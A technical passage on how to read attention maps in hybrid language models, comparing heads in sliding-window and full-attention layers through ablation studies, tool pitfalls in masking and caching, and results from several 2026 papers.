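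The Transformers library lets users supply their own mask, which Hugging Face's *Attention backends* recommends for patterns that the built-in functions can't express. The library then skips its own mask functions. In a model that mixes windowed and full-attention layers, a single supplied mask can therefore replace the masks of both layer types and remove the window from every windowed layer at once. This would also change the states that reach the layer under study. To remove the window from only one layer, a researcher has to intervene in that layer's attention function.

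### Separating position from content with random tokens

If a head still attends locally when the prompt is made of random tokens, its locality depends on position or on something else that all tokens share. Most of the slash heads that Cheng and colleagues tested stayed local on such prompts.

In a windowed layer, the band appears whatever the head has learned, because the mask doesn't depend on the tokens. Only the pattern inside the window can show learned locality. Suppose a head with *W* = 128 has a mean lag of 3 on ordinary text. If the lag stays near 3 on random tokens, the preference for nearby tokens is mostly positional. If it rises to 60, the head's locality depended on real text, and the remaining band comes almost entirely from the mask.

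A rise doesn't prove that the head was matching grammar, because random sequences are very unlike the training data and may produce unusual states in the layers below the head that disturb a positional pattern as well. A gentler control is to shuffle the words of an ordinary text, which keeps their frequencies but breaks up most phrases. Another is to insert a few words between two related words. A content head's attention should move to the related word's new lag, while a positional head's should stay at the old one. Both controls follow from the definitions of the two kinds of head, and Cheng and colleagues used neither in their experiment.

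The random prompt should be as long as the ordinary text. Otherwise the two maps have different baselines, and a change in mean lag may only reflect a difference in the number of permitted keys.

### Removing the head or the distant keys

None of the tests so far shows whether the model needs the pattern. Researchers can test this by ablation, removing a component and measuring how the output changes.

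One can test whether a full-attention head needs distant tokens by restricting it to recent ones and scoring the model on text that depends on distant information. The first few tokens should stay available so that the head keeps its attention sink.

The automated research system FARS (2026) tested whole layers this way and wrote up the study in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*. It gave the full-attention layers of the model Qwen3-4B a sliding window, one layer at a time, and measured how much each change lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct answer tokens.

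FARS then kept full attention only in the quarter of layers that this measure ranked highest. The model scored 64.6 percent on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 65.0 percent when half the layers, spaced at regular intervals, kept full attention. Further analysis suggested that the ranking reflected how much layers depend on distant tokens, not just their general sensitivity to changes. These results are good evidence that the measure finds useful differences between layers, but they cover one model and one benchmark. They also provide little evidence about single heads, since a layer may contain both local and long-range ones.

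In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly limited each type of layer in trained hybrid models to about 2,048 tokens at inference.

A head that already has a window has no distant keys to remove, but its window can be narrowed. Cutting the window from 128 to 16 tokens would remove 1 percent of the attention weight in the head with steadily falling weights and 87.5 percent in a uniform head. If the uniform head's output barely changes, the head did attend across a wide band, but its output depended little on that width.

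Ablation can understate a head's importance when another head can do the same job, and it can also overstate it. Setting a head's output to zero gives the later layers an input they may never have received in training, and the resulting errors may be unrelated to locality. Replacing the output with its average over many texts usually disrupts the later layers less.

### Faults in the tools

Some bands, and some missing bands, come from the software that produced the map.

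Fast attention programs get much of their speed from not storing the full matrix of weights, so they may not return it. In the Transformers library, the weights are an optional return value. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper needed the weights to time individual words, but two fast methods didn't support requesting them. The usual solution is to switch to the slower "eager" method. At 10,000 tokens, one layer with 32 heads then produces 3.2 billion weights, or 6.4 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so computing only a few rows is often more practical.

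**Requesting the attention weights can change the mask.** The forum question *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?* includes a map for the sentence "Cats chase dogs" in which the first token gives 35 percent of its attention to itself and 65 percent to later tokens. Under the causal mask, its weight on itself should be 1. Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* describes a bug that would explain this, in which the masking went wrong only when the user requested the weights. Several other models, including Gemma and OLMo, used the same code. The developers added tests that the fast and slow methods give matching outputs, and anyone who switches methods to draw a map can run the same check.

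Researchers who write their own attention function in Transformers must also register a matching mask function. Hugging Face warns that the library otherwise passes no mask, and the sliding window can vanish without an error message. Another mistake is to supply a mask of ones and zeros where the software expects zeros and minus infinities. The software then adds the ones to the logits, so each permitted key gets *e* ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a forbidden key with the same original logit. If a head's original logits were all equal, its attention map would show a band about 2.7 times as bright as its surroundings, with no zeros, and the head would look like a full-attention head with mild learned locality.

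TransformerLens replaces undefined weights with zeros, so if a faulty mask removes every key in a row, the map shows a blank row instead of an error. Summing each row catches this, since the weights should sum to one unless the model has a learned sink term.

**A shifted key axis.** During generation, a windowed layer may keep only the latest keys, so the first column of a row no longer stands for the first token. With *W* = 128, the row for token 10,000 has 128 columns, which stand for tokens 9,873 to 10,000. The true position of a key is

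$$j = \text{column} + \text{offset},$$

with an offset of 9,872 in this case. Someone who ignores the offset will read attention to the previous token, in column 127, as attention to the 127th token of the text.

The error gets worse when a program stacks the rows of successive tokens into a map. The previous token is in column 127 every time, so a head that always attends one step back produces a vertical stripe that looks like an attention sink, instead of a diagonal. If the cache overwrites old slots in rotation, as in the original design of Mistral 7B, the columns aren't in text order. With 4,096 slots, token 10,000 goes into slot 1,808. Running the finished text through the model in one pass without a cache avoids both problems.

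A fixed-size cache can cause the reverse confusion. Hugging Face explains that this cache reserves space in advance and masks the unused part. Full-attention rows can then have a block of zeros on the right that is unrelated to the model's window.

The zeros begin at lag *W* in TransformerLens and in Modular's drawing, but at lag *W* + 1 in software that doesn't count the current token as part of the window. An edge that is off by one position may therefore reflect a different definition of *W*, or a real mismatch like the one onnxruntime corrected. Comparing the edge with the one in the software that trained the model shows which it is.

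**Lines lost in small pictures.** A plot of a long text has fewer pixels than the map has cells, and the result depends on how the program shrinks it. Suppose a map of 100,000 tokens becomes a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels:

| Method of shrinking | A head that always attends to the previous token |
|---|---|
| Keep every hundredth row and column | The line disappears, because only lags of 0, 100, 200 and so on remain |
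| Average each block of 100 by 100 cells | The line fades to about 1 percent of its brightness |
| Take the highest weight in each block | The line stays bright but appears at least 100 tokens wide |

With the first method, a head that attends only to the current token would keep its line at full brightness, so two nearly identical heads would look completely different. Cropping the map to a few hundred tokens at full resolution avoids all three distortions. Plotting the average weight against the lag also avoids them, and the edge of a 128-token window then appears as a sudden drop to zero at lag 128, regardless of the text's length.

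## How do heads in full-attention layers compare with heads in windowed layers?

In models that mix the two kinds of layers, the full-attention layers do most of the retrieval from far back in the text. But full-attention heads can put most of their attention on nearby tokens, and a head with a wide window can match content thousands of tokens back. Most of the evidence is about whole layers, and only a little is about single heads.

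### Seven models that differ in half their layers

Qiao and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, training seven versions of a small language model. One has full attention in every layer. In the other six, every second layer uses a method that needs less compute. Three of these models use windowed attention, with windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens respectively, and the other three use recurrent designs (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet). All seven have the same training data and depth, and nearly the same size. Most of the analysis uses models with 217 million parameters and 18 layers, trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens.

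The team measured prediction error on short web texts and also on LongPPL, a form of perplexity that counts only tokens whose prediction benefits from distant text. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, selects these tokens. Let $\ell$ be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, once with the full preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk. The token counts if

$$\ell_{\text{chunk}} - \ell_{\text{full}} > 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_{\text{full}} < 2.$$

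The full text must therefore make the correct token more than 7.4 times as probable and give it a probability above 13.5 percent. In government reports averaging 13,300 tokens, only about 78 tokens in each qualified. So few tokens would barely affect ordinary perplexity, which was the weakness of Google DeepMind's tests on Gemma 3.

On short texts, the seven models performed about equally well. On LongPPL they differed widely early in training, and the model with the 2,048-token window did worst. The gaps shrank as training continued.

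### Cutting off distant tokens in one kind of layer

Qiao and colleagues then took the trained hybrids and limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers sharply raised the error on long-range tokens in all six models, while limiting the other layers hardly changed it.

The second result was certain in advance for the three window hybrids, because their windows cover at most 2,048 tokens and the limit removes nothing from their windowed layers. It is more informative for the recurrent hybrids, whose recurrent state can in principle carry information from the start of a text. When the team reset the state so that it covered only the preceding 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, those models lost little performance. Their recurrent layers had evidently kept little long-range information that the predictions needed.

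Limiting the full-attention layers is informative in every model. In the hybrid with 2,048-token windows, the limit gives all 18 layers a similar window. By the stacking rule, information could still travel about 36,900 tokens, more than twice the length of the test texts, yet the predictions became much worse. The model had never trained under this limit, and a model that had might pass more information along. A lost attention sink is a less likely explanation for the worse predictions, because every softmax layer in these models has a learned sink term like the one in gpt-oss.

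### Where a distant fact enters the model

A second experiment looked for the layer at which information about a distant fact reaches the last token. The team hid one of eight numbers in each of 10,000 texts, each 16,000 tokens long, and ended each text with a question about the number. They then used a simple classifier to identify the number from the last token's state after each layer. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

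The table gives the percentage correct in the middle layers, counted from 0. In the hybrids, odd-numbered layers have full attention.

| Layer | Type in the hybrids | Full attention throughout | *W* = 128 | *W* = 512 | *W* = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | windowed | 14.1 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 29.0 |
| 7 | full | 14.5 | 39.2 | 22.6 | 34.2 |
| 8 | windowed | 16.5 | 33.1 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| 9 | full | 47.7 | 76.6 | 86.2 | 69.0 |
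| 10 | windowed | 95.3 | 61.5 | 78.6 | 66.2 |
| 11 | full | 92.8 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 72.8 |
| 12 | windowed | 92.3 | 69.1 | 81.4 | 64.6 |
| 13 | full | 89.6 | 85.0 | 75.6 | 61.4 |

With the 128-token window, accuracy rises at every full-attention layer shown and falls at every windowed layer. The model with full attention throughout gains nearly all its accuracy in layers 9 and 10. The hybrids have a window in layer 10, so they can't use that layer in the same way.

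A windowed layer can't fetch a distant number directly, so the architecture explains part of this pattern. The recurrent hybrids are again more informative. In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 74.4 percent at layer 9, which has full attention, then fell to 63.8 percent at the next layer, which is recurrent.

The drops show that logistic regression recovered the number less accurately, which doesn't prove that a layer erased it. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of classifier. After layer 10 of the full-attention model, logistic regression reached 95.3 percent, while a random forest using the same states reached only 18.4 percent.

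### Why a wider window can delay retrieval heads

The model with the widest window starts slowly on LongPPL, even though it has the same kind of full-attention layers as the other hybrids. Qiao and colleagues propose that wide windows weaken the training signal for retrieval, an effect they call "Large-Window Laziness". With a 2,048-token window, the model can predict most next tokens from what lies inside the window, so attending farther back in the full-attention layers brings little improvement. With a 128-token window, many useful tokens lie outside, so training rewards long-range attention much sooner.

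One piece of evidence is a measurement of how strongly distant tokens influence predictions. With $e_{T-d}$ for the input vector of the token *d* positions before the end of a text, and *s* for the sum of the model's output scores, averaged over the last 20 positions, the influence at distance *d* is

$$G(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{T-d}} \right\rVert\right].$$

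The team calculated this influence for Llama-3.1-8B on long documents. It was well above its floor between 512 and 2,048 tokens and levelled off at that low floor beyond about 2,048. A 2,048-token window therefore covers nearly the whole range in which the influence is above the floor, while a 128-token window leaves much of that range to the full-attention layers.

This curve comes from Llama, a different model that was already trained, so the argument depends on the curve reflecting the text rather than Llama's particular behavior. An average can also hide rare tokens that depend strongly on distant context, and LongPPL was developed because such tokens exist.

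Retrieval heads provide more direct evidence. The team saved checkpoints of each 217-million-parameter hybrid up to about 21 billion training tokens. In the last checkpoint, they selected the two heads that attended most strongly from a question to a hidden fact, then traced them back through the earlier checkpoints. In the model with the 2,048-token window, these heads' attention stayed diffuse for longer, and their query and key parameters took longer to approach their final values.

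Separate 4,000-step runs measured how strongly training adjusted each head. With the 2,048-token window, the main retrieval head received little effective training until about step 1,500 (roughly 1.6 billion tokens in the larger of the two sizes). Other heads in the same model showed no such delay, so a generally slow start to training is unlikely to be the cause.

However, Qiao and colleagues searched for retrieval heads only in full-attention layers. They would have missed a head with a 2,048-token window, even though such a head could learn to retrieve a fact from 1,500 tokens back. Windowed heads may now do the retrieval at moderate distances, which would fit the proposed explanation well. Testing these heads with facts placed inside their windows would show whether they do.

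### How long the advantage of a narrow window lasts

The largest models in the study have 665 million parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, far less than commercial models. They also trained on long texts from the start, whereas developers usually begin with short texts and extend the length later. Results at the two largest sizes already differ. The table gives average scores on eight retrieval tasks with 16,000-token texts:

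| Model | 217 million parameters | 665 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention throughout | 36.0 | 67.1 |
| Window of 128 in every second layer | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| The same, without position encoding in the full-attention layers | 67.8 | 82.3 |

The hybrid beat the full-attention model by almost 14 points at the smaller size but was about one point behind at the larger size. A narrow window may therefore help small models learn retrieval without giving larger ones any lasting advantage.

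Removing the rotary encoding from the full-attention layers raised the average score at both model sizes. Without it, a head in these layers has to rely more on content, although the windowed layers still supply information about position, as in Muse Glimmer 30B. But the larger hybrid's score fell from 35.0 to 0.5 on a task that involves finding the most frequent words in a text.

The team also tried combining windowed and full-attention heads in each layer. This model's final errors were similar to those of the model with separate windowed and full-attention layers, but it improved more slowly on long-range tokens.

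### Full-attention layers in recurrent hybrids

Bandarkar and colleagues compared the full-attention layers of four recurrent hybrids with those of similar models without recurrent layers. The hybrids' full-attention layers gave a larger share of their attention to the most recent tokens, in every language tested and regardless of depth. If full-attention layers specialized in distant text when other layers could handle nearby tokens, that share should have been smaller. The paper gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't define how many tokens count as recent, so the size of the difference is unknown.

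Attention sinks may explain part of the difference. In one of the four pairs, Qwen3.5 has an output gate in its full-attention layers and the older Qwen3 does not. Such a gate can free most of the attention that the first token would otherwise receive. Suppose attention to the first token fell by as much as Qiu and colleagues measured, and the freed weight went to the other tokens in proportion to what they already received. A head that gave 30 percent of its attention to recent tokens would then give them 54 percent, without any change in how it ranked them. The gate can't explain the other three pairs, which don't differ in this way.

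Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that recurrent hybrids may reserve some local tasks for full attention. A possible reason is that a recurrent layer's fixed-size state may not preserve exactly which token came just before. Their suggestion is compatible with the retrieval results, because a full-attention layer can give most of its attention to nearby tokens while a few of its heads retrieve distant ones.

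Their training experiments give this idea some indirect support. They converted three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-4B to Gated DeltaNet and trained the result on text in 27 languages to imitate the original. The usual arrangement puts the full-attention layer last in each group of four. Four other arrangements, all with full attention in the first layer, came closer to the original model, with an average excess error of 0.045 to 0.050, compared with 0.071 for the usual arrangement. The gains were largest for languages such as Telugu, Tamil and Burmese. They favour the explanation that the first layer helps to assemble words from their pieces, which is a local task.

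The training texts were only 1,024 tokens long, so a first layer with a 1,024-token window would have computed the same thing as one with full attention. The benefit therefore can't have come from access to more distant text.

Window hybrids behaved differently when Bandarkar and colleagues examined token states instead of attention weights. They measured how similar a model's states are for a sentence and its translation. In ordinary models, the similarity rises smoothly towards the middle layers and falls near the end. In recurrent hybrids, it changes abruptly around the full-attention layers, most of all at the first one. The two window hybrids they examined, OLMo 3 and Tiny Aya, had smooth curves like those of ordinary models.

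That result doesn't show whether full-attention layers in window hybrids attend more locally, because differently distributed attention can produce similar states. One of the four pairs in the comparison of attention weights gives a hint, because its model without recurrent layers was OLMo 3, which has windows in three quarters of its layers. OLMo 3 shares its training data with OLMo-Hybrid, which makes this the best-matched pair. If the pair follows the general pattern, full-attention layers attend more locally alongside recurrent layers than alongside windowed ones. A plausible reason is that windowed layers can already attend to individual neighbouring tokens.

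### Induction heads in both kinds of layers

Gemma 2 allows a comparison of individual heads within one model. The most useful heads for this are induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Alice Smith" occurs once and "Alice" occurs again later, an induction head at the second "Alice" attends to the earlier "Smith" and makes "Smith" a more likely prediction. The head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, as in the simplified transformer that Cheng and colleagues analysed.

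The standard test uses a random sequence of *n* tokens, repeated once. Only the repetition makes the second copy predictable. A head's induction score is the average attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token after its first occurrence.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, surveyed the 208 heads of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They ranked heads by how far their output departs from a prediction that uses only the average attention between types of tokens and ignores word order. Four of the top fifteen are induction heads:

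| Layer, counted from 0 | Head | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 17 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 22 | 4 | 0.35 |

Every other layer in Gemma 2 has a 4,096-token window. Two of these heads are in even-numbered layers and two are in odd-numbered layers, so two must be windowed and two must have full attention. The default configuration doesn't show which type of layer comes first. If the first layer is windowed, as in Gemma 3, then layers 4 and 22 are windowed and the strongest induction head is in a full-attention layer.

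The induction test can't distinguish full-attention heads from windowed heads in Gemma 2, however long the test text is. When the text is a start marker followed by two copies of an *n*-token sequence, an induction head should attend to the token *n* − 1 positions back. Gemma 2 accepts 8,192 tokens, so *n* can be at most 4,095 and the lag at most 4,094. A windowed head can attend up to 4,095 positions back, so the target is always within reach, even when the text is nearly twice as long as the window.

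In gpt-oss, the same test would give every windowed head a score of exactly zero if the random sequence had 129 tokens or more, because the mask would hide the target. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that windowed layers contain no induction heads.

The rest of the ranking shows no obvious divide either. Of the fifteen heads that depart most from the order-free prediction, eight are in odd-numbered layers and seven in even-numbered ones, and the counts are reversed for the fifteen that depart least. Both kinds of layers therefore contain heads that depend strongly on the particular context and heads that hardly do. This isn't surprising with a window as wide as 4,096 tokens.

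On a repeated sequence, induction heads and slash heads both produce a line parallel to the diagonal. Changing *n* distinguishes them, because only the induction head's line moves to the new lag. On ordinary text, the induction head's line may not appear. When Adler and colleagues measured individual tokens in ordinary web text, the strongest induction head in Gemma 2 ranked only 203rd of 208 by its departure from the order-free prediction. A researcher who looked only at maps of such text could easily miss what this head does.

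### Does the shape of the window affect what heads learn?

*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the shape of a window matters as well as its size. In the image models it studies, the tokens are small patches of an image, and each may attend to patches on either side of it in the sequence. Some heads attend mostly to objects and others to the background, and the study measures how clearly each head separates the two.

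For each image, the team added up the attention that every patch received from a head. Let *p* be the probability that a random object patch received more than a random background patch, with ties counted as half. The head's score is

$$\max(p,\; 1-p),$$

which is 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation. The index for a model is the average over images, layers and heads.

He and colleagues trained 32-layer image models that had full attention in four layers and differed in the other 28. They trained each version with and without a learned sink term:

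| Attention in the 28 layers | Index without sink term | Index with sink term |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.606 | 0.611 |
| Separate chunks | 0.577 | 0.579 |
| Sliding window, patches in chunk order | 0.588 | 0.597 |
| Sliding window, patches row by row | 0.600 | 0.598 |

Heads were most specialized with full attention, but chunking caused most of the loss of specialization without it. A sliding window lets neighbouring patches interact even if a chunk boundary would have separated them. Arranging the patches row by row helped further, because patches close together in the sequence were then more often close together in the image. Text already has a natural order, so the gain from rearranging patches has no direct counterpart in language models.

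The index is an imperfect measure of stable roles because random variation pushes it above 0.5. A head with *p* = 0.6 on one image and 0.4 on the next scores 0.6 on both, although it favoured objects in the first and background in the second. He and colleagues do report that heads kept the same preference across the images they analysed, but the small differences in the table come from a single training run per design.

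Existing models give the ranking some support. Eleven image encoders with full attention averaged 0.631 and five with chunked attention averaged 0.585, with no overlap between the groups, but the models also differ in training and data. The results concern how attention divides between objects and background, and don't show that full-attention heads in language models specialize more than windowed ones.

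### What local attention can express that global attention cannot

Windowed heads might also complement full-attention heads instead of being a cheaper substitute. Li and Cotterell proved a version of this for idealized transformers that compute with limited numerical precision and have no positional encoding. They asked which sets of strings such a network can recognize, whatever the length of the string. Take strings made of the letters *a* and *b*:

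| Task | Global heads only | Local heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string start with *a*? | yes | no | yes |
| Does it end with *a*? | no | yes | yes |
| Does it contain *a* directly followed by *b*? | no | no | yes |

Global heads in this setting can detect whether something occurred earlier, but not whether it occurred immediately before. In a long string that alternates between *a* and *b*, every token after the second has both letters behind it, so checking which letters came earlier gives the same result at all of these positions and doesn't identify the most recent letter. A head that attends only to the preceding token can identify it. Local heads can't identify the first letter of a long enough string, because even a stack of them reaches back only a fixed distance.

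The third task needs both a local head to detect that *a* comes directly before *b* and a global head to carry that finding to the end of the string. Together, the two kinds of head can check that a string consists of "ab" repeated any number of times, which amounts to matching brackets that never nest, but they can't check brackets that nest two deep.

In this theory, a window of one token is more powerful than any wider one. A head that attends to the last two tokens without position information can detect that they include an *a* and a *b*, but not their order. Adding a suitable position signal to the tokens removes this disadvantage. For a window of two, marking each position as odd or even is enough.

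Practical models have positional encodings, and the full-attention heads in Gemma 7B show that rotary encoding can produce a previous-token head. This is consistent with the theory, which covers strings of every length, because Barbero and colleagues' proof about such heads assumes a maximum text length. In Li and Cotterell's experiments on artificial languages, neither rotary nor sinusoidal encoding made up for missing local heads. Models with both local and full-attention heads recognized more of the languages and did better on strings longer than those in training.

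The theory gives a reason to expect that, in window hybrids, windowed heads will handle nearby tokens and full-attention heads will handle distant ones. Some full-attention heads may still be local, since they can also learn to attend to nearby tokens.

### What a clean comparison needs

A good comparison of heads in full-attention and windowed layers holds the model, the text, the window and the depth constant. Comparing the average map of all windowed layers with that of all full-attention layers would mix several differences together.

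Depth can distort the comparison because earlier layers tend to contain more heads that attend to adjacent tokens. In the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the first five layers are all windowed. Suppose heads have a mean lag of 3 in those layers and 100 in all others, whatever their mask. The windowed layers would then average 83 and the full-attention layers 100, even though the mask had no effect. Comparing each full-attention layer with the windowed layers directly before and after it would leave a discrepancy only at the first full-attention layer.

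The text must be longer than the window, because otherwise the full and windowed masks are identical. It should also contain something for the heads to retrieve, such as a repeated passage, which can reveal an induction head that is inactive on ordinary prose. In a windowed layer, this works only if some of the repetition falls within the window. Including repetitions both inside and outside the window would distinguish what windowed heads can do from what the mask prevents.

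Before heads in the two kinds of layers are compared, the full-attention weights need to be cut off at the same window and renormalised, as in a windowed layer. In models such as Gemma 3 and Muse Glimmer 30B, a second difference remains because the two kinds of layers use different rotary bases or position encodings.

Comparing heads within one hybrid model keeps the training data and the text's tokens the same, but it can't show what the windowed heads would have learned without their masks. The two kinds of layers train together, so one kind may not learn a function that the other already performs. Finding out what the masks change requires two models that differ only in their masks.

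Two of the models from Qiao and colleagues nearly isolate the effect of the mask. They were trained on the same data, but layer 10 has full attention in one and a 128-token window in the other. A researcher could run both on the same long texts, apply a 128-token window to the full-attention weights, and compare the distributions of mean lag and entropy across the 12 heads. Individual heads can't be matched by number, because head 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in the other. The layers below would still supply different hidden states to layer 10, and the researcher would need several training runs of each model to distinguish the effect of the mask from chance.
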